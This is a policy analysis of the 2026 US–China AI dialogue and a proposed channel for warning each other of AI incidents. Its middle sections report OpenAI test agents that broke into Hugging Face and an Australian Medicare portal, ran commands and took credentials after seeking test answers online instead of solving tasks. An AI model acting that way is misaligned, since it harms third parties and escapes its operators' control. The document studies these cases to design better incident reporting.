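The two governments described their agreement separately, as they had in Lima. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua published a short official report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and the Chinese Commerce Ministry issued a statement on 28 September, which Global Times summarised.

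| | White House | Xinhua and the Commerce Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)", which both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange", by November 2026 | The next round, in November (Xinhua) or before the end of November (Commerce Ministry) |
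| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Leaders of the dialogue | Not named in the passage | Bessent and He, within the trade talks |
| Human control | Not mentioned in the passage | Not mentioned |

Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for AI, "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This was a polite way to avoid adopting the term, and Chinese officials still say "AI".

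The difference in terms is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. If a later American official read "SI incidents" in that sense, a break-in by an ordinary AI agent might not count as one. One sentence saying the two terms are equivalent would prevent this.

Washington's and Beijing's versions of the promise may also call for different meetings. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, while the Chinese texts promise another round of the dialogue. Washington could therefore have kept its version with a conversation between Trump and Xi, but Beijing's seems to require a session between negotiators.

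Neither side's text mentions human control, although Xi had called for it at the White House that week. In these texts, the two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they did not agree that AI must remain under human control or on how to keep it there.

### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

Bessent came closer to Xi's language on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase could mean the same as human control or something weaker, since a person can be formally in command of an AI system without being able to see what it is doing or correct it.

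Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which they had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the summit went ahead on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent made his statement about human involvement in military decisions the next day.

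The summit produced no published plan for the dialogue. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, said in the article that summits were unlikely to change the relationship much and that people should not have excessive illusions.

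It is unclear whether the November round took place, and the two governments have not made any results public. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, after preparing the agenda and participant list online and in person. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. In that article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

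Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. They confirmed the plan in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The G20, a forum of large economies, probably won't contribute much on AI. The United States, as host, cut back the summit's agenda and treated it as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting, according to sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI in Miami would have to come from the two presidents, who will also have chips and tariffs to discuss.

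### What Beijing wants

Xi has repeated the phrase about human control in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen, so it is settled policy. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that it reflects growing concern in China about whether either government can contain AI. But the phrase sets no limits by itself. It is compatible with building more powerful models as fast as possible, provided someone says they are under control.

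In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that was more explicit about the danger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials learn from *Qiushi* which ideas are acceptable, so the essay will make it easier for them to raise the subject, though it does not commit the government to act.

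Beijing also wants Washington to stop using safety as a reason to hold China back. Before the September talks, Chinese state television set two tests of American good faith: whether Washington would separate real threats from technological competition, and whether it would have its own companies audited first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Republic World in May that China hoped the United States would separate AI governance from "technological containment". The audit test is more useful because anyone can check whether the United States has met it. The first test is harder to apply, since a model that helps hackers is both a security threat and a competitor's product.

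China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, with rules based on a broad consensus of countries. This would give China more influence than it would have in a small group of rich democracies, because it has many partners in the developing world. China also has a principled argument, since countries that build no frontier models would still suffer if one escaped. The new organisation in Shanghai does not fit this policy well, because China founded and promotes it outside the UN.

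Beijing does not want to slow down. Lee says Chinese officials see AI agents as a chance to leapfrog competitors, so they will probably write rules for agents while speeding up their use. The target of 70% adoption by 2027 suggests she is right. Trump said in September that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. He may therefore have been partly correct, if he meant that China would not accept limits on its own development.

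Beijing has been vague about everything else. Xiao, deputy director of a Tsinghua centre with close knowledge of the unofficial talks, writes that China has not published a clear agenda or specific aims for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. This is unusually direct criticism from a Chinese institution, and Beijing would have good reason to act on it if it wanted results.

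### What Washington wants

Trump's position has changed several times. He wanted some guardrails in May, wanted to leave AI alone in September, and spoke of joint guardrails in November. On 14 September he called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he described the technology as "almost completely good" but also said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful," according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

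These remarks reflect a fairly consistent view. Trump thinks the United States is far ahead and that general rules would cause it to lose that lead, but he doesn't object to specific arrangements with Xi that don't restrict American companies, such as a warning channel. A limit on training larger models would restrict them.

Bessent has a clearer agenda. He favours modest, voluntary safeguards and has shaped the administration's policy in that direction, according to the Los Angeles Times. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents, and he says it wants "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats". But he sees cooperation on safety as an addition to American dominance. After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times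 reported.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, set a limit on the talks after the September summit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This conflicts with China's wish for a UN role, but it need not prevent a bilateral agreement, since two governments can warn each other about incidents without involving a world body. The conflict would become more serious if they wanted other countries to join, because Beijing would want the UN to organise the wider agreement and Washington would refuse.

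### Chips, distillation and the trade negotiators

Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks. China's Foreign Ministry led its delegation, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Under the September 2026 arrangement, the two men who negotiate tariffs are also in charge of AI. According to a Fudan University analysis written around the May summit, the trade teams meet often and have a stable working relationship, so the dialogue was likely to lean towards trade-related issues such as export controls.

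He Lifeng is a vice premier and Bessent has Trump's confidence, so either can get a decision that a science official could not. They are also used to reaching agreements. But neither is an expert on AI, and most of the people who understand frontier models work in companies and universities. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and recommends a technical working group that meets regularly.

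The greater danger is that safety becomes something to bargain with. Chinese negotiators might, for example, offer to report incidents at their companies if the United States relaxes its rules on renting chips. The United States would then have to choose between giving China more compute, which helps it build more capable models, and going without a warning system that it wants and that would make both countries safer. The two governments could avoid this choice by agreeing not to trade safety measures for anything else. Each has some reason to agree, since a warning is useful to the country that receives it.

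The presidents' new trade bodies make a similar separation. In May the presidents set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips and AI, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. This makes it easier to agree on tariffs, but it also makes the AI dialogue, which is part of the wider trade talks, one of the few places where Chinese officials can complain about chips to an American who can act on their complaints.

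Bessent's role shows how hard the subjects are to separate. His department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule of 16 November, three days before the summit that was supposed to advance his dialogue. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. American officials could answer that export controls protect national security and should not wait for a convenient date. Both points are reasonable, but the timing made it harder for Chinese officials to defend cooperation at home.

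Distillation causes a similar problem. The United States accused Chinese companies of it in April, before the Beijing summit, and the Chinese embassy called the charges baseless. In September, before the Washington summit, the United States repeated the accusation, named six companies and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the accusations are true, American companies will be reluctant to describe their safety methods to firms they think are copying their models. Beijing will also be reluctant to let Chinese companies disclose anything if it thinks the accusations are a pretext for sanctions.

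A dialogue on AI that depends on the trade negotiators could end over a dispute about minerals as suddenly as cooperation with China's nuclear laboratories ended over a spying accusation. The governments must decide whether to extend their trade truce by 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November. Democrats, who did well in the midterm elections, want stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January.

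### Sincerity and advantage

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, argues that Beijing uses safety talks for advantage. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, he said that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about what terrorists might do with AI. As evidence, he notes that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

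He therefore recommends that the United States apply pressure first, by closing every loophole in its export controls while limiting any dialogue to safety. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and thought tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its word for fear of American retaliation.

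The Mythos episode partly supports this argument, because Chinese officials took more interest in talks after they saw from an American model how exposed they were. But they may have been responding to the danger more than to the American lead. McGuire's plan also requires the United States to accept at least modest limits on its own AI, and he does not explain why a country with a two-year lead would do so. Maximum pressure would also increase China's fear of an American victory, and in the game with invented numbers, a government that fears its rival's victory more needs more assurance before it will restrain itself.

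Beijing has also held up purchases of Nvidia's H200, which is odd if it mainly wanted chips. Bessent was still speaking of a "paucity of orders" in November. McGuire could reply that Beijing wants the best chips and the machines to make its own, and that Chinese security officials distrust the H200 although Chinese AI companies want it. The evidence is mixed, but it counts against the simplest version of the theory.

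Chinese observers also have reasons to doubt American motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in the summer that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The November chip rule seemed to confirm the prediction about controls. These doubts are consistent with Sullivan's point that Beijing fears a trap, and Trump expresses a similar suspicion when he complains that China wants to stop American progress.

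Either government could be sincere without being generous. China has networks that an American or a criminal could attack with a model like Mythos, and the *Qiushi* essay shows that warnings about losing control have reached the Party's own publications. The United States has something to lose from its proposal for warnings, because American companies run the most capable agents and it would probably have to report more embarrassing accidents than China would. A government can be sincere about the danger and still seek an advantage.

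Speeches are poor evidence for choosing between these views, because a cynical government would give them too. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is sincere. If a sincere government would have made Xi's statement in Shenzhen 95% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, hearing it should raise the observer's estimate only to 54%. Now suppose a sincere government would voluntarily report a serious incident at a Chinese company in the first year 40% of the time, and an insincere one 5% of the time. Such a report should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. A year without one should lower it only from 50% to 39%, since there may have been no incident or officials may not have known of one. These numbers are also invented, but they show why one act that an insincere government would be unlikely to take would be stronger evidence than many statements.

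Some of this evidence may appear soon. The attendance list for the next round would be informative, because the absence of Chinese technical experts in 2024 was the clearest sign that Beijing had other priorities. A published Chinese agenda that covered more than export controls would answer Xiao's criticism and part of McGuire's. China would provide stronger evidence if it kept the dialogue going through a dispute over chips, when it had nothing to gain on trade. Xi's decision to go ahead in Shenzhen three days after the new chip rule is weak evidence of this kind, because he also wanted to protect the trade truce.

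The United States can be tested in similar ways. It could accept the same audits for its own companies that it wants for Chinese ones, and it could report an American accident before journalists found it. It could also show that its warnings about Chinese models are based on tests that Chinese engineers can repeat. If American officials raised safety only when announcing sanctions or asking China to restrict open-weight models, Beijing would be right to suspect a trap.

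## A channel for warning each other of AI incidents

After the Washington summit of September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It is their most practical agreement on AI, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

### What the two governments agreed

Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The two governments would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel on 26 September, but VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither side explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would operate or which agency would use it. On 12 November, EconoTimes'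 *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* still described the channel as under development. Neither government has since announced that it is open.

The governments have not named the officials or technical staff who would send and receive warnings. Nor have they required companies to report anything, although a company will usually know about an escaped agent before its government does. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Asia Society warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

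Two incidents from the summer of 2026 help to show what the channel would need. Both involved OpenAI's agents, and neither victim was Chinese.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the problems. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, broke into part of its systems, and took passwords and private code. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

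| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it run | Nothing |
| 5 July | A second alert came after agents had taken over an internal service | Staff found the takeover and shut the service down; tests resumed on 7 July | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the break-in | It detected an intruder that week |
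| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told the police | Nothing about its own role | An AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe | Still nothing about its own role | No more than before |
| 20 July | The companies compared evidence | Its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI told it so |

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. It conceded in its technical report that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

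Suppose the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar Chinese platform run by Alibaba. Its engineers would have found an autonomous attacker in their systems and, like Hugging Face's investigators, an OpenAI address in the evidence. They could easily have concluded that an American company or spy agency was attacking China. Washington could not have sent a warning to correct them before 20 July, when OpenAI learned what its agents had done.

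The channel would have been more useful for asking a question than for sending a warning, because no warning would have been sent during the most dangerous week. On 14 July, for example, Beijing could have asked whether an American company was running agents that matched what ModelScope had found. OpenAI already knew that agents in one of its tests had taken over an internal service, so it might have made the connection several days earlier.

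Hugging Face and OpenAI also trusted each other. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would probably have been slower to say so, and might have needed its government's permission.

### The agent in the Australian health portal

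In June OpenAI gave an experimental model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model got into a non-public part of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, read internal files and created new ones. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

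The agent got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI discovered this only when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that the company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* recounts that they reported it the same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

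The news therefore took 92 days to reach the head of government. For the first 54 days, apparently nobody knew about the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. Meanwhile, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, five weeks after another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system.

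The email was also a poor warning. It described a "security vulnerability", so it looked like an ordinary report of a software flaw. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, but its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The company apologised in that statement for its handling of the response.

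If the portal had been Chinese, a warning would have been even more valuable than in the ModelScope example. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, while the Australian government never noticed the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has asked investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without a warning, Chinese officials in the same position might never have known about the agent, or they might have found its traces themselves in early September, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and wondered why nobody had told them.

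A channel between governments could have cut the nine days to a few hours, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked. It could have removed most of the 29 days only if OpenAI had been required to tell Washington.

### The parts of a working channel

Companies can report only the incidents they detect, so they would need to keep records of what their agents do outside company networks and search those records promptly. OpenAI had the evidence of the Medicare breach but did not look for it until after the Hugging Face incident.

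Companies would also need to report incidents to their own government, with a lower threshold than for warning a foreign one. The takeover OpenAI found on 5 July affected nobody outside the company, so it would not have justified warning Beijing. But an American regulator who heard about it might have asked why the tests resumed two days later. Neither country has a general reporting requirement, although some American states require reports of the most serious incidents and China plans its own rules. Australia is considering one, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

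The governments would then need a threshold for warning each other and a standard form for the message. The form should list which systems the agent touched and when, what it did, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. The sender should mark which details are confirmed and which are provisional, since OpenAI's first account to Australia was incomplete or wrong. The victim needs enough detail to find the damage, but not an explanation of how the model learned to break in.

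Someone who can understand a warning must be available to receive it at any hour. Chinese technical experts were absent from the 2024 Geneva talks, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. A warning about an agent's behaviour would be of no use to a diplomat who had to wait until after the weekend to consult an engineer. The engineers also need suitable tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so it turned to Z.ai's open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. For the gravest cases, such as an agent in a nuclear command system, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the message should quickly reach both leaders.

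Finally, the governments would need a rule on what the recipient may do with a warning. The recipient should be free to protect its systems, ask questions and claim compensation, but it might promise to keep the warning confidential for a week and not to treat it as an admission that the other state had attacked. No court could enforce such a promise, so the main penalty for breaking it would be that the other state stopped sending warnings.

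### A sample threshold

The following rule is one possibility. Each government would warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system run on its territory had, against its operators' intentions, entered or disrupted a computer system in the other country, if the AI system also did at least one of the following:

- ran commands or changed something there;
- reached secret or personal information;
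- interrupted a service that people depend on;
- might still be active.

The table compares this rule with two triggers that experts described to VOA. Triolo expects the governments to report when an agent accesses websites or other online resources without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the third case, another of OpenAI's Australian incidents, agents found an exposed access key and used it to read survey totals from a Victorian health agency.

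| Case, if the victim had been Chinese | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Warn | Probably no warning | Warn: agents ran commands and took private data |
| Medicare portal | Warn | No warning | Warn: the agent ran commands and wrote files |
| Victorian health agency | Unclear | No warning | No warning: agents only read totals |

A threshold of serious harm would produce few false alarms, but it would have missed both main incidents. A threshold of unauthorised access covers both but is hard to apply to the Victorian case, because OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible. The sample rule can be applied without first settling that question.

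If OpenAI had also had to tell Washington within 72 hours of recording the Medicare breach, Washington would have known by 15 August, and a Chinese victim would have known by 16 August. The Australians heard 25 days after that. Even with this rule, neither Beijing nor Washington would necessarily know if a Chinese open-weight model caused an incident from a server in Brazil.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

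During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct line, which operators tested every hour. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

The line carried almost nothing else until the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would have a similar purpose, letting one side explain an action that looks threatening before the other can misread it.

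The hotline did not guarantee honest messages. When President Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, which Carter did not believe. The hotline also did not require either side to send anything. But the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war required each side to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war.

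A hotline between leaders would suit an AI emergency that could start a war, but not the Medicare breach, which a president would have no reason to handle personally.

### The International Health Regulations

The *International Health Regulations* are the rules under which countries report dangerous disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Member states rewrote them in 2005, after China took about three months to report SARS. The regulations are more useful than the hotline for designing an AI incident channel, because health officials had to answer most of the same questions.

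Each country has a contact point reachable at all times. Officials assess whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The WHO can also ask a country about reports from other sources, and the country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. Beijing would have needed to ask that kind of question in the ModelScope example.

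In practice, countries have been slow to report and have punished others for reporting. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Under the regulations, such measures should be based on scientific evidence and be no stricter than necessary, but the WHO cannot force governments to comply.

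The same could happen with AI. If Washington reported an escaped agent and Beijing responded by banning the developer's products, American officials would hesitate before reporting the next one. The channel would also have no equivalent of the WHO to press for answers. The Trump administration has taken the United States out of the WHO and opposes global governance of AI, so the two governments would have to question each other directly.

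### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but their record of communicating in crises is discouraging. In April 2001, before the military line existed, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. Kurt Campbell, a White House official, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

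Beijing has also cut off contact deliberately. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two armed forces resumed high-level talks only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. Chinese officers may also need political approval before saying anything to an American.

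Calls do sometimes get through. In October 2020 and January 2021 the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

An AI channel has an advantage over these lines because the recipient of a warning learns about its own systems. A Chinese official who ignored a warning would leave a Chinese agency exposed. The governments could make warnings even easier to accept by sending them in writing, since a duty officer can take a written message without having to speak for the Party. They could also agree to keep the channel open when they suspend other talks, although either could break that promise.

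### Reasons to stay silent

A rival may learn from a warning what an unreleased model can do and that a laboratory failed to contain it. American companies may reveal little extra by sending one, since OpenAI's technical report is already public and contains far more detail than a warning would need. Chinese companies and ministries publish less about their failures, so they would reveal more by reporting.

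Intelligence agencies would also have reason to object to some warnings. If an American AI agent accidentally gets into a Chinese government network, American officials learn of a way in, which China would close if warned. Washington would have to decide in advance, probably at the presidential level, that warning China takes priority over keeping that access. Beijing would face the same decision about American networks.

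A state might also disguise an attack as an accident. Its hackers could enter a rival's network and, once caught, blame a rogue agent. The timing of the message offers some protection. A government that sends a warning before the victim has noticed anything gives up its access to the network, which a spy would rarely want to do. An excuse made after the victim complains deserves less trust, because the attacker gives up nothing by making it. Evidence would help too. OpenAI could show that its agents at Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and it let two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine their behaviour. Chinese officials might not trust those groups, but a spy agency inventing such an accident would have to fake a large and consistent set of records.

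Once a channel exists, a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems and has received no warning may assume the attack was deliberate. That assumption could be wrong, because the developer may not know about the incident yet. OpenAI did not know about one of its two incidents for about a week, or about the other for nearly two months. The two governments could agree not to treat silence as evidence of a deliberate attack until one of them has asked about the incident. The other would then have 24 hours to reply, even if only to say that it was checking.

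### The case for starting small

Many experts think the governments should start small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each side sees the risks and what it can do at home. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations about incidents would be an important starting point. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the consultant George Chen expects substantive progress only after the two sides have built trust. Chris McGuire, who is sceptical of Beijing's motives, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

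Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. The Moscow hotline supports this argument, since its operators had practised for almost four years before anyone needed it. The US–China defence line shows that a channel can exist for years without the two sides making a habit of using it.

A small start would therefore have to include regular use of the channel. Each government could name a duty office and send a test message every week. Their engineers could then rehearse with the Hugging Face incident, which is already public. They could pretend that the victim was Chinese and time how long a question from Beijing takes to reach the right person at OpenAI. Then they could reverse the roles and imagine a Chinese company's agent in an American hospital's network. Neither exercise would require revealing secrets,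 and both would expose any failure to answer before a real emergency.

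## Exchanging tests and safety research between rivals

In November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, but he did not say which practices. In the same speech, he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences on AI, The Straits Times reported.

Sharing knowledge about testing can make AI safer wherever people use it, but it can also strengthen a rival's AI or reveal a secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling language models to think step by step, which makes them do much better on many tasks. Evaluators use this instruction to measure a model's best performance, and developers have built it into some of their products. An American official who had passed it on as a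 testing tip would also have improved Chinese models.

### Four risks of cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers led from Oxford, ask four questions about any joint work on AI safety:

- Might it advance the most capable AI everywhere? Training models on human feedback, for instance, made them both safer and more useful.
- Might it help the rival more than it helps one's own side?
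- Might it reveal secrets about something else, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks?
- Might it give a dishonest partner an opening, for example to hide a backdoor in shared software?

They then rate four kinds of work. *Verification* means ways to check a claim about an AI system or its chips. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* includes shared computers and software, and *evaluations* are tests of what models can do or tend to do.

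| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

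They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the harder two. The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. Protocols are so safe mainly because they contain what everyone already knows, so rivals would learn little from sharing them. The exchange Bessent described is mostly about evaluations, which could teach rivals more but also carry more risk.

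All 22 researchers work at Western institutions. A Chinese team might have added a fifth risk, that the stronger partner would use cooperation to set the rules.

### Four things the governments might share

Suppose both governments want to test for dangerous autonomy by checking whether an agent will leave the computer to which its operators have confined it. They could safely share a description of what counts as failure. Sharing the tasks themselves requires more care, because developers might train their models on published tasks and get good scores that mean little. Each side could publish some tasks and withhold others. The techniques for getting a model to perform at its best are the most sensitive part, since they can directly improve a product. Each government can also keep its scores private, unless it wants to reassure the other.

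Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a hostile developer can use a good measure of a dangerous ability as a target when training a model. This is a reason to start by exchanging tests of whether an agent stays within its limits when it has the chance to exceed them. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test would at worst have a model that only appears obedient, which would be a problem for the test's designers but would not give the developer a new weapon.

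Bucknall and colleagues do not assess *interpretability* research, which studies a model's internal workings, but their questions apply to it. A developer who understands why a model makes mistakes can build a better one, so sharing an interpretability method might advance AI everywhere. The method would help a Chinese company more than an American one if it showed how to get the same performance from fewer chips. Examples taken from an unreleased American model might reveal how its developer built it. Sharing a method offers fewer opportunities for sabotage, because each side can write its own software and use it on its own models. Researchers could avoid much of the danger by demonstrating the method on an open-weight model and withholding findings that mainly improve performance.

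The United States and China could use the same form for reporting AI incidents, such as an escaped agent. A blank form contains no secrets and makes no model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a common definition of an AI incident would let countries compare their domestic records, even if they never exchange the reports. The political risk is that either government could try to word the definition to cover the other's accidents but not its own, just as states and companies have used international standards to favour themselves.

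**Access to an unreleased model** is the riskiest of the four. A visiting tester could collect answers for distillation, look for weaknesses to exploit later, or learn how far ahead the developer is. Bucknall and colleagues think a tester is unlikely to do harm without anyone noticing, but the developer might notice too late. Alternatively, the developer's own government could run an agreed test and report the result, though the other side would have to take it on trust. The test could also run in a sealed computing environment that hides the test's contents from the developer. Early trials suggest this can work.

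American companies and officials are unwilling to offer access to their models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, according to Brookings, which advises keeping such access off the agenda. The United States also needs a trade less than China does. Its engineers can download most leading Chinese models and test them without asking, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, while Chinese engineers can study the best American models only from outside, if at all.

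### What national institutes have tested together

Governments that trust each other have already tried joint testing. In 2024 several of them formed a network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises, two of which tested models in Mandarin, but no Chinese body is named as a participant in any of them.

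| Exercise | Led by | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
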